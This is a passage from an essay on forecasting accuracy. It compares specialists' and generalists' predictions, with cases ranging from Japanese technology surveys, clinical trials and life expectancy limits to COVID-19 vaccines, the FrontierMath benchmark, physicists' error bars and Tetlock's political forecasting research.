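| Fifth (1992) | 2007 or 2011 |
| Ninth (2010) | 2023 (2032 for general clinical use) |

Topics with two dates in the table appeared in both the medical and life-science parts of the survey. Between 1977 and 2010 the expected date moved from 1993 to 2023, so after 33 years of research the expected wait had fallen only from 16 years to 13. In 1992, the experts also expected an HIV vaccine by 2003, and there is still none. These errors resemble the one scientists attribute to futurists.

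In other cases, however, progress came sooner than the experts expected. In the fifth survey, they forecast that 46 life-science topics, nearly half of those in the field, would be realised in 2010 or later. The panels judged that 29 of these had been fully or partly realised by the end of 2009. In energy and space, only one or two topics came early. The sixth survey, carried out shortly before February 1997, gave 2015 as the date for cloning livestock from body cells. In February 1997, scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep cloned in this way. Yokoo attributes such misses partly to the use of the median forecast, which can hide a far-sighted minority, and warns against assuming that everything in the life sciences must take a long time.

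The 29 topics that came true early are weaker evidence of excessive caution than they appear. Kuwahara reported that 84% of researchers in the life sciences forecast theoretical achievements and only 16% practical ones, whereas in energy and industry more than 80% forecast practical achievements. A prediction that scientists will clarify how ageing works can count as partly realised after modest progress, whereas a prediction of a new kind of power station requires someone to build one. Yokoo lists thirteen topics from the fifth survey that came true more than five years early, all of which the panels judged only partly realised. Nine concerned life science or medicine, including one predicting that scientists would clarify the mechanism of ageing and apply the knowledge to anti-ageing therapy.

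Technical problems were the most common reason for failure overall in Yokoo's list, and in medicine they accounted for more than 75% of unrealised topics. Costs were also a major obstacle in energy, transport and space, and in communications about 30% of the unrealised topics in the fourth and fifth surveys lost out to another technology. But if specialists mainly overlooked obstacles to adoption, most failures should have come from costs or lack of demand. The experts seem to have underestimated the difficulty of the science itself, where specialists should have the greatest advantage.

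The British evidence is harder to interpret because the programme was rushed. *The UK technology foresight programme* (Brandes, 2009) assessed the estimates that experts had given in the Technology Foresight Programme, but errors in them may have causes other than optimism. The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, complained that very tight timetables had pressured panels to reach conclusions before they had fully analysed the data, and that the organisers had briefed panels poorly about their objectives. Experts who answer in a hurry may give bad forecasts about any field, even one in which they have no stake.

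### Clinical trials and replications

Clinical trials avoid some of these problems because they have definite outcomes within a few years and the scientist who runs a trial is a specialist in exactly what is being forecast. Benjamin and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked hundreds of lead investigators how likely their own trials were to succeed on the main measure, to recruit enough patients and to finish on time. On all three questions, their estimates tended to be higher than the actual rates.

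For the main result, the investigators' average Brier score was about 0.25, no better than answering 50% every time. They did worse on recruitment and timing. They had some ability to tell successful trials from unsuccessful ones, but their overoptimism cancelled out the benefit. Most of the investigators contacted did not reply, and those who did may have been unusually optimistic. The recruitment and timing results are especially informative because they depend on practical obstacles that an experienced investigator has met before.

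Cancer researchers were also too hopeful about experiments that were not their own. Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman (2017), in *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?*, collected forecasts about a project that repeated prominent laboratory experiments in cancer biology. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeated experiment would again find a statistically significant effect. In the five replications that had reported results, none did. If each had really had a 75% chance and they were independent, the chance of five failures would have been

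0.25⁵ ≈ 0.001

or about one in a thousand. Five results are too few to establish the true rate, but they are enough to make 75% look much too high.

This finding casts doubt on the argument that specialists are cautious because they know how often published results fail to repeat. Researchers with a higher h-index, a measure based on how often other scientists cite a person's papers, forecast more accurately, while those with more expertise on the specific topic did worse. Highly cited researchers may be better judges of evidence, and topic specialists may be attached to their topic's results, but the study could not establish either cause.

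### The gene-count pool and Markram's simulated brain

Specialists can share an error that has little to do with optimism. In 2000, geneticists at a meeting at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York opened a betting pool on the number of human genes. The bets eventually ranged from about 26,000 to more than 150,000. The lowest bet won in 2003, when the estimate was below 25,000, and the current count of genes that code for proteins is about 20,000. The pool rewarded the closest number, so bettors had a reason to pick numbers that others had not chosen, yet every bet was too high. This mistake did not flatter their own work or promise a cure. When specialists all err in the same direction, as they did here, averaging their answers doesn't help.

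Henry Markram's promise of a simulated brain is a clearer example of a specialist overselling a field. Markram is a neuroscientist who led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which built computer models of rat brain tissue. At a TED conference in Oxford in July 2009, he said scientists could build a simulated human brain within ten years. In 2013 the European Commission chose to fund his Human Brain Project as a ten-year programme, with a planned budget of about a billion euros. Two years later, Blue Brain published a simulation of about 31,000 rat neurons. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, nearly three million times as many. Nobody had simulated a working human brain by 2019, or by 2023, when the European project ended.

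The promise came before the large grant, which fits the idea that competition for money favours bold forecasts, but it does not show whether Markram exaggerated or sincerely believed his date. It is also weak evidence about the average neuroscientist. In 2014, hundreds of other neuroscientists signed an open letter arguing that the project was too narrow and might well fail to reach its goals. Specialists can also be too pessimistic about their own fields, as experts on solar power were when they expected its price to fall more slowly than it did.

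Markram's date was also earlier than Kurzweil's date for copying minds into computers, although copying a mind is harder than simulating a brain in general. Like Linden, Markram was a neuroscientist with long laboratory experience, so ignorance of biology cannot explain his bolder forecast. One difference is that Markram was forecasting the success of his own project.

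## The case that specialists are too sure of what cannot be done

Shortly before scientists announced the birth of Dolly, the Japanese experts expected cloned livestock in 2015. The science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke thought this kind of mistake was typical of eminent scientists. In *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962), he stated his first law, that a distinguished but elderly scientist who says something is possible is almost certainly right, but one who says something is impossible "is very probably wrong".

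Clarke described two ways in which scientists wrongly deny that something can be done. In a failure of nerve, they have all the facts they need to see that it is possible, but they refuse to accept it. In a failure of imagination, they reason well from the known facts, but nobody has yet discovered the decisive one. For example, the philosopher Auguste Comte wrote in 1835 that people could never learn the chemical composition of the stars. Astronomers soon learned it by using the spectroscope, which spreads starlight into its colours. Clarke did not blame Comte for failing to imagine the instrument, but he thought too much knowledge of a subject could "clog the wheels of imagination".

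There is a less colourful way to explain the same error. Specialists know the obstacles on the route that their field is following, and they judge a technology's prospects by that route. They know much less about routes that nobody has found, or tools that another field may supply. Just as outsiders treat the steps they overlook as certain to succeed, specialists in effect give unknown routes no chance at all. Suppose that a specialist correctly gives the known route a 10% chance of success by 2050, and that there is also an independent 20% chance that somebody finds another route that works by then. The chance of success is

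1 − (0.9 × 0.8) = 0.28

or nearly three times what the specialist would say.

But nobody knows how to arrive at the 20%. Clarke held that breakthroughs cannot be anticipated, but also that no forecast that ignores them can be valid. A forecaster who agrees must still choose a number, and studying the known route helps little. The best guide is probably the base rate, which is how often new routes have appeared in the same field before.

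### Rutherford on atomic energy and Newcomb on flight

Clarke's main example was Ernest Rutherford, the physicist who discovered the atomic nucleus. Rutherford spoke about splitting atoms at a scientific meeting in Leicester on 11 September 1933, and reports of his words differ. According to *Nature*'s report, *Atomic Transmutation* (1933), he warned that hopes of getting power this way were "the merest moonshine". Today in Science History reproduces wording from The Times that is equally unqualified. But in the version quoted by historian Lawrence Badash (1986), Rutherford limited his claim to "the means at present at our disposal" and to present knowledge. If he included those conditions, his statement was true.

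Rutherford also had a sound technical reason for his remark. As the American Nuclear Society explains in *Anniversary*, he was talking about firing protons at atoms, and accelerating the protons takes more energy than the broken nuclei release. He had not allowed for a self-sustaining reaction. Physicist Leo Szilard recalled in *England 1933* that he was on a London street that autumn, thinking over the remark, when he saw how a nuclear chain reaction might work. Chemists in Berlin discovered the reaction he needed, uranium fission, in 1938, and the first chain reaction ran in Chicago in 1942.

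Rutherford was therefore right about the obstacle to the method he knew, and wrong only if he meant to rule out every other method. Clarke concluded that the leading expert in a field is not the most reliable guide to its future. Szilard's example complicates that conclusion, because he was also a physicist and needed specialist knowledge to see the alternative.

The famous American astronomer Simon Newcomb published an essay on flying machines on 22 October 1903, eight weeks before the Wright brothers' first powered flight. In the version he reprinted in *Side-lights on Astronomy and Kindred Fields*, he wrongly argued that no combination of known materials, machinery and forces could make a practical machine in which people would fly long distances. He thought he had demonstrated this as completely as any physical fact could be demonstrated.

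Newcomb's demonstration relied mainly on a law of scale. Doubling every dimension of a flying machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives it only four times the wing area, so each square foot of wing must carry twice as much. He inferred that the smallest machines would fly first. In an earlier article, quoted by Futility Closet in *Down to Earth* (2009), he had predicted that the first successful flyer would be a watchmaker's work and would carry nothing heavier than an insect. He also thought that an aeroplane would fall "a dead mass" as soon as it stopped, and he considered only steam and electricity as sources of power.

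The law of scale is correct, but as Newcomb admitted, it applies only to machines of the same design. The Wrights used a light frame of wood and cloth with a petrol engine, all of which existed when Newcomb wrote, and glider pilots had already landed safely many times. Newcomb therefore misjudged the obstacle itself, even though he had access to the evidence. Clarke called this a failure of nerve. When an aviator flew from St. Louis to New York in 1911, Scientific American's *Atwood and his St. Louis-New York Flight* recalled Newcomb's demonstration with some amusement.

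Newcomb did not lack imagination, however. In the original essay, which Today in Science History quotes, he thought it "quite likely" that the twentieth century would reveal natural forces that let people fly between continents faster than any bird. He expected this to come from a great discovery, perhaps about gravity, and doubted that ingenuity with existing means would achieve anything. This is almost the opposite of the error Clarke's explanation predicts. Newcomb was also an astronomer writing about engineering, so his essay is weak evidence about how specialists judge their own fields.

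### Failed denials and forgotten ones

In the same essay, Newcomb made a claim of impossibility that has held up. He called it futile to make a balloon by pumping the air out of a thin hollow shell, because no known material would withstand the outside pressure. More than 120 years later, nobody has flown one. He also cited the problem of squaring the circle, which mathematicians had proved impossible. People who collect foolish predictions have no reason to include correct ones like these.

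Clarke's "very probably" is a claim about how often scientists are wrong when they call something impossible, and a list of their failures cannot support it. If scientists called a thousand things impossible and thirty of them happened, they would have been right 97% of the time, but a writer could still list thirty embarrassing examples. Testing the law would require a list of such denials compiled without regard to how they turned out.

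A few topics have a fuller record of specialists' predictions than Clarke's anecdotes provide, though no such record covers science as a whole. Specialists published many upper limits on life expectancy, researchers surveyed vaccine specialists before the first COVID-19 vaccine arrived, and mathematicians commented publicly on how long a set of problems would remain beyond AI. In these cases, a specialist can name a real obstacle and still misjudge how long it will last, so it is worth checking the predicted date separately from the obstacle.

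### Ceilings on life expectancy

Life expectancy is the average age at which people would die if death rates at every age stayed as they are now. In *Broken limits to life expectancy*, demographers Oeppen and Vaupel (2002) compared published upper limits on it with the life expectancy of women in whichever country held the record. Swedish women held the record in 1840, at a little over 45 years, and Japanese women held it by 2002, at almost 85. The record had risen in a nearly straight line for 160 years, by almost three months a year.

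Specialists repeatedly declared that the rise in life expectancy was about to end. In 1928, the statistician Louis Dublin estimated the lowest death rate that each age group could reach and calculated a maximum life expectancy of 64.75 years. He did not have the figures for New Zealand, where non-Maori women had already reached 65.93 in 1921. In 1990, the public health researcher Jay Olshansky and his colleagues wrote that people aged 50 should not expect to live more than 35 further years on average unless scientists learned to control the basic rate of ageing. Japanese women passed that limit in 1996. Oeppen and Vaupel examined the limits published from 1928 to 1990 and found that populations had exceeded them an average of five years after publication.

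This is much better evidence than a few anecdotes, because Oeppen and Vaupel examined a whole class of forecasts. It still overstates the failure somewhat, because the five-year average leaves out the ceilings set after 1990 that had not been broken by 2002. Oeppen and Vaupel also compare the ceilings with life expectancy in the world's best-performing country, while Dublin had worked from American life tables when American life expectancy was about 57. But a ceiling is supposed to hold everywhere, so it is wrong if even one country exceeds it.

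The specialists' account of the obstacle has lasted better than their numbers. Preventing deaths in old age adds far less to life expectancy than preventing deaths in childhood. If doctors save 1% of all babies from dying in infancy and each lives to 80, life expectancy rises by

0.01 × 80 = 0.8 years

If they instead save 1% of the population from dying at 85, and each of those people lives five more years, it rises by only

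0.01 × 5 = 0.05 years

Before 1950, most of the gains in life expectancy came from lower death rates among the young, and those gains can happen only once. The straight line continued after 1950 because death rates among older people fell faster than specialists had thought possible. A critic quoted in the Los Angeles Times article *We Can Live Far Longer, Study Says* objected that Oeppen and Vaupel had looked only at the mathematics and were "completely ignoring the biology". This is an expertise-based critique, an objection that uses specialist knowledge of the obstacles to challenge a forecast, and it resembles what Linden said about Kurzweil's trends.

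The critics were partly right about what came next. Oeppen and Vaupel had suggested, as a reasonable scenario, that record life expectancy would keep rising at the same rate and reach 100 in about six decades. On that path it would have been about 90 in 2023. Life expectancy that year was about 87 for Japanese women and about 88 for women in Hong Kong, who had taken over the record. The pandemic explains some of the gap, but the rise had slowed before it began.

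Olshansky and colleagues replied in *Nature Aging* in 2024, using data from ten long-lived populations. According to the abstract, which Farrelly (2024) quotes in *Nature Aging Analysis on Radical Life Extension*, gains in life expectancy have slowed since 1990. The researchers thought it unlikely that more than 15% of women and 5% of men would live to 100, and called radical life extension implausible in this century unless medicine can markedly slow ageing itself.

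*The Battle for Long Life Has Been Accomplished* presents the slowdown in life expectancy gains as confirmation of what Olshansky and colleagues forecast in 1990, which it describes as a plateau at a life expectancy of about 85 years, or 88 for women and 82 for men. Oeppen and Vaupel had tested a different claim from the same 1990 work, that life expectancy at age 50 would not exceed 35 further years. That limit was broken after six years, but the expected slowdown did arrive. Olshansky and colleagues were therefore wrong about how far life expectancy could rise before it met an obstacle, but they seem to have been right that the obstacle existed. People who extrapolated the past trend made the opposite mistake and missed a slowdown that a specialist in ageing had predicted.

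### The Austad-Olshansky wager

Olshansky has also bet on the question. In 2000, Steven Austad, a biologist who studies ageing, said that the first person to reach 150 was probably already alive. According to The Herald, Olshansky assumed a reporter had misquoted Austad and phoned him to check, and the two men agreed to bet. On 15 September that year, each put $150 into an investment fund. Austad's descendants will collect if, by 2150, someone born in or before 2000 has lived to 150. According to McCann, in *Wanna Bet?*, the person must also still be of sound mind, and Olshansky bet that 130 would be the upper limit.

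The two doubled their stakes in 2016, when the original $300 had grown to $1,275. *The Long Term Wager on Living to 150* (Fight Aging!, 2016) reports that the fund could exceed $200 million by 2150 at the same rate of return. The head of the American Association for the Advancement of Science will pick three scientists to decide the winner.

Both men are specialists in ageing, so knowledge of the subject alone cannot explain why one is so much bolder. They also agree about much of the biology. Olshansky said on a podcast from the research institute Aventine that "something bizarrely different would have to happen" for the oldest age on record to rise from 122 to 150. Austad does not expect ordinary medical progress to achieve that either. He is betting that drugs will slow the ageing process, an exception that Olshansky and colleagues allowed for in 1990 and again in 2024. The two disagree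 about how likely a new tool is to arrive in time, and knowing the present obstacles does little to settle that.

Events since 2000 mildly favour Olshansky. In the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Life expectancy may be reaching upper limits* (2024), the biologist William Mair notes that average life expectancy rose between 1990 and 2019 in the countries studied, while maximum lifespan did not change. In 2016, Austad pointed to drugs such as rapamycin that lengthen animals' lives, and to a large trial of the diabetes drug metformin that was about to start. Eight years later, the trial still lacked the money to begin. Austad nonetheless told The Herald that he was "more convinced than ever". Nobody alive today is over 120, so he cannot win before the mid-2050s, and Olshansky cannot win until 2150.

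The terms of the bet are clear, but they are little evidence of calibration, because an even bet shows only that each man thinks his own side more likely than not. Olshansky could have taken it while believing there was a 40% chance that someone would reach 150, although his remarks suggest that he thinks the chance is far lower. Other specialists also disagree about maximum lifespan. In 2016, a team that included geneticist Jan Vijg claimed a limit of about 115 years, and Kwon reports in *Evidence for Human Lifespan Limit Contested* that five groups of researchers published rebuttals the following year. Specialists have also disagreed about whether engineers could repair the damage of ageing piece by piece.

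### Vaccine specialists in 2020

Forecasts of the first COVID-19 vaccine are easier to judge, because the outcome was known within a year. Before 2020, vaccines commonly took about ten years to develop. The mumps vaccine of the 1960s, usually cited as the fastest, took about four. In March 2020, Anthony Fauci, the head of the US institute for infectious diseases, said that a COVID-19 vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. Paul Offit, who had helped invent a rotavirus vaccine, told CNN he thought that timeline was "ridiculously optimistic".

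In late June 2020, Kane, Kimmelman and colleagues at McGill University collected more systematic forecasts for *Expert Forecasts of COVID-19 Vaccine Development Timelines* (2020). They surveyed 28 vaccine specialists, most of them academics in Canada and the United States, with an average of about 25 years in the field. On average, the specialists' best guess was that the general public in those countries would have a vaccine in September or October 2021, with June 2021 as the earliest date and July 2022 as the latest.

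US regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December 2020, and health workers began to receive it three days later. By 19 April 2021, every adult in the United States was eligible. The specialists had expected the general public to wait about 15 months, but Americans waited about ten. The actual date was earlier than even the specialists' average "earliest" date, so their range was too narrow as well as too late. US officials, who had talked of early 2021, came closer, but they had the advantage of knowing how much money their government was about to spend.

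One event cannot show that vaccine specialists are generally too cautious. All 28 were forecasting the same vaccines, so whatever sped those vaccines up made all their forecasts wrong. The specialists also gave a 40% chance that the first large trial would fail to show that a vaccine worked. The trial succeeded, but they had considered that more likely than not, so the result does not count against them. Experts in the Japanese survey of 1992 were too optimistic in expecting an HIV vaccine by 2003.

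In 2020, specialists judging the field as a whole were too doubtful, but Sarah Gilbert, who led the University of Oxford's vaccine project, was too hopeful about her own project. In April she said her team's vaccine could be ready by September, but British regulators did not authorise it until 30 December. Investigators who forecast their own clinical trials were also too hopeful.

The specialists described the obstacles fairly well. Developers did have to test the vaccines on tens of thousands of people, wait for enough participants to catch the disease, and manufacture doses on an enormous scale. But they did much of this at the same time instead of in sequence. If testing and preparing a factory each take nine months, doing one after the other takes 18 months and doing both at once takes nine. Companies normally wait for the test results before preparing a factory, because most vaccines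 fail and factories are expensive. In 2020, governments paid for doses in advance and so bore the cost of failure. Infections were also so common that researchers did not have to wait long for cases, which shortened the trials.

New tools also helped. The first two vaccines authorised in the United States used messenger RNA, a molecule that carries instructions for making a protein. Regulators had never authorised such a vaccine before. The companies could design one from the virus's genetic sequence without growing the virus, and researchers already knew which protein to target from years of work on related coronaviruses. More than a hundred candidates were in development by the middle of 2020, so a specialist who multiplied the chances of success along a single route would have greatly underestimated the chance that at least one would succeed. The specialists got the date wrong mainly because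 they assumed the usual order of steps, funding and number of attempts, and only partly because they underestimated a technology.

### Mathematicians and FrontierMath

The mathematicians' forecasts were harder to make because they depended on progress in a field other than their own. In November 2024, Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, released FrontierMath, a test made up of hundreds of new problems with answers that a computer could check. Many of the problems would take a specialist hours or days. The best AI systems at the time solved less than 2%. Epoch asked several eminent mathematicians to look at some of the problems. Terence Tao, a Fields medallist, expected them to "resist AIs for several years at least". Timothy Gowers, also a Fields medallist, said that getting even one right would be well beyond what AI could do at the time.

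Gowers was describing the present, so later progress does not contradict him. Tao did make a forecast, but he gave no probability or exact date. In December 2024, OpenAI reported that its o3 model had solved about 25% of FrontierMath. This did not clearly refute the forecast, because the set also contained easier problems, and Epoch explained that the mathematicians had commented on the hardest. OpenAI had also funded FrontierMath and had access to most of it. The version of o3 that OpenAI released scored only about 10% when Epoch tested it.

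Later results are less ambiguous. In July 2025, Epoch added a fourth, harder tier to FrontierMath, on which the best system at first scored about 5%. Epoch then found errors affecting 42% of all FrontierMath problems and released a corrected version in June 2026, with 43 problems in the top tier. QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on that tier in September and later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. Epoch declared the tier saturated, meaning it was too easy to show differences between the best systems.

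That was 22 months after Tao's remark. His estimate of "several years at least" was too long, since the phrase can hardly mean less than two years and the problems AI had now solved were meant to be harder than the ones he had seen. But the sample is only a few mathematicians, and Epoch had an obvious reason to publish remarks about how difficult its new test was. Anyone looking for examples today is also more likely to pick a test that AI has beaten than one it has not.

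Tao had justified his forecast by noting that AI systems learn from examples and that only about a dozen relevant papers existed for some of the problems. He was right about the scarcity, but it was much less of an obstacle than he thought. Developers had begun to train models to reason at length before answering and to reward them for correct answers, so the models could practise on many other kinds of problems and apply what they learned. This is probably the main reason that so few close examples sufficed, although OpenAI has not published enough about Astra's training for outsiders to be sure.

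In the vaccine case, the specialists named real obstacles that money and planning could reduce. The obstacle Tao named was real for people and for the AI systems of a few years earlier, but it did not hold back newer systems for long. To foresee this, he would have needed to know how AI training was changing, which was outside his specialty. Biologists who forecast how well AI would do on a virology test were in much the same position, since they too knew more about the task than about the system attempting it.

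## The case that forecasting skill matters more than subject knowledge

The vaccine specialists of 2020 understood the obstacles, but their range of dates was still too narrow. People who value forecasting skill above subject knowledge would have expected this, because they regard calibration as a separate skill that researchers do not acquire just by studying vaccines. Forecasters acquire it by stating probabilities for many events and soon learning which of them happened. They can also improve their forecasts by starting from base rates and averaging many people's judgments.

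Suppose a company asks whether a new drug will succeed in human trials, and about 10% of such drugs do. This one did unusually well in animals, and results that good are twice as common among drugs that later succeed as among drugs that fail. The animal results therefore double the odds of success from 1:9 to 2:9, which is a probability of about 18%. A specialist who thinks only about the animal results might say 50%. Starting from the 10% base rate guards against this mistake, but the forecaster still needs someone who knows how much weight to give the animal results.

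Averaging works because different people's errors partly cancel out. If three people give an event probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.64, 0.25 and 0.04, for an average of 0.31. Their average forecast, 50%, scores 0.25. In general,

score of the average forecast = average of the scores − variance of the forecasts

so the average forecast never scores worse than its members do on average. But averaging does not help when everybody errs in the same direction, as in the gene-count pool, and it can make forecasts too cautious. Suppose that two people start from a base rate of 50%, and each has separate evidence that raises the probability to 70%. Somebody with both pieces of evidence should say 84%, but the average of the two forecasts is still 70%.

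### Weather forecasters

US weather forecasters work in nearly ideal conditions for learning calibration, because they make the same kind of forecast every day and soon find out whether it rained. *The Use of Credible Intervals in Temperature Forecasting* (Murphy and Winkler, 1975) reports that the National Weather Service has routinely given probabilities of rain since 1965.

Murphy and Winkler concluded from US programmes, in *Reliability of Subjective Probability Forecasts of Precipitation and Temperature* (1977), that weather forecasters can give reliable probabilities for rain and for the day's highest and lowest temperatures. The temperature result is especially relevant to forecasts of dates. Their *Credible Interval Temperature Forecasting* (1974) describes an experiment in which forecasters gave a range of temperatures and the probability that the true one would fall inside it. Most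 people asked for such ranges make them far too narrow.

People who forecast technology get feedback much more slowly than weather forecasters do. Suppose a forecaster is right only 70% of the time when she says 90%. Over 20 such forecasts she expects 18 successes and gets about 14, which is enough to make her suspect she is overconfident. A weather forecaster can collect 20 outcomes within a few months, but someone who makes one ten-year technology forecast every year must wait 29 years for 20 outcomes.

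Experience without good feedback can make people more confident but no more accurate. *Overconfidence over the lifespan* (Prims and Moore, 2017) gives the example of police officers, who grow surer with experience that they can detect lies, although they seldom learn promptly whether a suspect was lying. The paper also reports five studies of age and overconfidence, in which people guessed strangers' weights from photographs. In the first, older participants guessed no more accurately than younger ones but were slightly more certain of their estimates of how well people had done. The pattern was strongest when participants gave probabilities and did not appear when they gave ranges, so the effect of age depends on how researchers measure confidence.

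Weather forecasters, however, are also specialists who have studied the atmosphere and use computer models. Without that knowledge they could still be well calibrated by giving the base rate every day, but their forecasts would be of little use. Their success is therefore good evidence that feedback can make specialists well calibrated, but not that subject knowledge is unimportant.

### Better-centred but narrower ranges

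McKenzie and colleagues tested what subject knowledge adds when people have not had this kind of practice. They recruited 43 information technology (IT) professionals, many from large companies such as IBM and Hewlett-Packard, and 92 students at the University of California, San Diego. Everyone answered 20 questions about the IT industry and 20 about the university. Each group was expert on one subject and novice on the other, so differences in age or education between the groups could not easily explain the results.

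Participants gave a 90% range for each answer and were told to expect about four misses in 40. Half of the questions asked for percentages, such as the share of the university's students who were graduate students (13.9%). The others asked for quantities, such as the number of personal computers shipped worldwide in 2001 (134 million).

| Type of question | Experts' hit rate | Novices' hit rate | Experts' ranges compared with novices' |
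|---|---|---|---|
| Percentages | 44% | 41% | Better centred and narrower |
| Quantities | 43% | 36% | Better centred but not narrower |

The experts fell far short of a 90% hit rate on both types of question, and their small lead on percentages could easily be due to chance. Their lead on quantities was statistically reliable, which gives some support to the scientists' claim. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that students did worse on quantities because many of the IT figures were in the billions, and they had trouble making their ranges wide enough for such large numbers. Even if that explanation is wrong, expertise closed only 7 points of a 54-point gap.

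People can know more without becoming better calibrated. As a simplified example, suppose the midpoint of a novice's range is equally likely to be off by any amount from 0 to 40 percentage points, and the midpoint of a specialist's range by any amount from 0 to 20.

| Forecaster | Distance the range extends on each side | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
| Novice | 16 points | 40% |
| Specialist with a range as wide as the novice's | 16 points | 80% |
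| Specialist with a range half as wide | 8 points | 40% |
| Well-calibrated novice | 36 points | 90% |
| Well-calibrated specialist | 18 points | 90% |

If the specialist's intervals were as wide as the novice's, the specialist's hit rate would be double the novice's. Halving the width makes the specialist look more precise but leaves the hit rate no better than the novice's. The experts did roughly this on the percentage questions.

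People may reasonably prefer narrow ranges, because a narrow range is more useful if it is right. McKenzie and colleagues compare two estimates of a house's price, $480,000 to $520,000 and $200,000 to $800,000. If the house sells for $525,000, only the wide range contains the price, yet most buyers would probably prefer the narrow one. Listeners can see immediately how narrow a range is, but may wait years to learn whether it contained the truth. A specialist who gives narrow ranges can therefore earn a good reputation before anyone can check the forecasts.

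Listeners seem to expect too much of experts. McKenzie and colleagues asked another 136 students to predict the results for the percentage questions. The students guessed that experts' ranges would contain the truth about 75% of the time and novices' ranges about 48%. Their guess was nearly right for novices but far too high for experts. Scientists who expect that learning more biology would make futurists less overconfident may be making a similar mistake.

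The experiment is a limited guide to forecasts because its questions were about existing facts, and the experts knew the subjects but did not estimate such figures for a living. But McKenzie and colleagues also describe a study in which professionals predicted exchange rates better than amateurs did, yet the two groups' 90% ranges contained the true value about equally often, between 40% and 56% of the time. In another study, graduate students of finance were more overconfident about share prices than undergraduates were. Professional auditors did much better. When they gave ranges for account balances with 98% confidence, 93% of the ranges contained the true value. But researchers had first trained the auditors to state probabilities, and the study had no novices, so either the training or the auditors' experience could explain their success.

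*Are experts overconfident?*, which reviews the wider literature, also concludes that experts give ranges that are too narrow, whether researchers define expertise by experience, knowledge or title. It adds that this is probably because nearly everyone's ranges are too narrow. People who are experts by experience or title also typically overestimate how often they are right, but the evidence about experts by tested knowledge is mixed. In the few studies that asked people to compare themselves with others, experts tended to rank themselves too low.

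### Physicists' error bars

Close knowledge of a subject does not seem to be enough for good calibration, even among physicists who measure fundamental constants. They know their instruments better than anyone else, and they publish each result with an error bar, a range that expresses how far off they think it might be. In *Assessing uncertainty in physical constants*, Henrion and Fischhoff (1986) compared historical measurements and recommended values with later ones and found that the stated uncertainties were consistently too small. For example, in 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended a value for the speed of light of 299,776 kilometres per second, give or take 4. The true value is about 16 higher.

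Henrion and Fischhoff point out that physicists have to use judgment to allow for systematic errors, which push every measurement in the same direction. A physicist can estimate random error by repeating a measurement, but repetition does not reveal a fault in the method. Some physicists may intend their error bars to cover only the errors they know about. A reader who took those bars as the full uncertainty would be overconfident, even though the physicists had reported them honestly.

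The problem has continued. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2017) analysed 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities from physics, medicine and other fields. If errors followed the usual bell curve, two results would differ by more than five times their stated uncertainty about once in 1.7 million comparisons. Such disagreements were up to 100,000 times as frequent, or about once in 17 comparisons. Medical researchers generally judged their uncertainties about as well as physicists did.

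These results qualify MacKenzie's idea that people who produce knowledge are less certain of it than those who use it. Producers may well be less certain than users but still overconfident. Technology forecasters face a harder version of the physicists' problem because they must allow for decades of unknown obstacles and discoveries, and they cannot repeat the measurement.

### National security officials

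Officials who work on foreign and military policy seem to be no better calibrated than the public, at least when they answer quickly. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) is based on about 63,000 judgments from 1,894 military and civilian officials attending advanced courses in Canada, Europe and the United States. Most questions concerned current facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Others asked for forecasts, and the officials showed similar biases on both kinds of question.

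When the officials said that a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true only about 57% of the time. Each such judgment had an expected Brier score of

(0.57 × 0.43) + (0.90 − 0.57)² ≈ 0.35

and they could have lowered it to about 0.25 by saying 57%. Over the whole survey, 68% of the officials scored worse than they would have by answering 50% to everything. They did know something, because the statements they thought likelier were true more often. Their overconfidence cancelled out the benefit, as it did for the scientists who forecast their own clinical trials.

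One group of officials and 775 members of the public recruited online took the same survey, and the two groups were about equally overconfident. Volunteers in the forecasting competition that produced the superforecasters were much better calibrated. Events they gave a 95% chance happened about 85% of the time, compared with 62% for the officials. But the volunteers answered different questions, so forecasting skill may not explain all of that difference.

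Friedman also tested whether officials could improve without learning anything about the subject. Before the survey, a randomly chosen group spent about two minutes reading that earlier participants had been overconfident and looking at a graph of their errors. This group had an average Brier score of 0.274, while the other officials averaged 0.291. The improvement is good evidence that calibration is partly separate from knowledge, since the reading contained no answers. But it was small, and both groups did worse than they would have by always answering 50%.

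A general warning against overconfidence could harm people who are already too cautious. Friedman mentions a study that found Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident across 1,514 forecasts. Those analysts wrote forecasts as part of their job, whereas the officials in Friedman's surveys gave quick, intuitive answers. Scientists might likewise be better calibrated when they write careful reports than when they answer a reporter's question.

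### *Expert Political Judgment*

The best-known evidence that specialists forecast poorly comes from Philip Tetlock's book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Starting in the 1980s, Tetlock asked people who studied politics and economics for a living to make probability forecasts about regions and topics inside and outside their specialties. Most of the forecasts were for one to five years ahead.

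Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues summarise the book's results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*. Specialists forecasting in their own fields struggled to beat generalists from other fields. They also struggled to beat simple extrapolation from base rates when forecasting changes in leaders, policies and economic indicators. But Tetlock and colleagues complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. The book did not find that experts were no better than chimps throwing darts, although people often cite it for that claim. The generalists were also highly educated professionals, so the results do not suggest that knowledge is useless.

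How people reasoned mattered more than what they specialised in. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's distinction between hedgehogs, who explain events by one big idea, and foxes, who draw on many ideas and readily admit exceptions. Foxes were more accurate and better calibrated. Hedgehogs did especially badly on long-range forecasts within their own specialties, probably because people who know a subject well can find facts to support their big idea whatever happens, which makes them more confident without making the idea truer.

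People on either side of the dispute about technology can reason like hedgehogs. A futurist might apply exponential growth to every question, and a biologist might answer every forecast by saying that biology is complicated. However, the finding that foxes forecast better than hedgehogs is a correlation. The two groups may differ in other ways, so a hedgehog who adopted a fox's habits might not forecast better.

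### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

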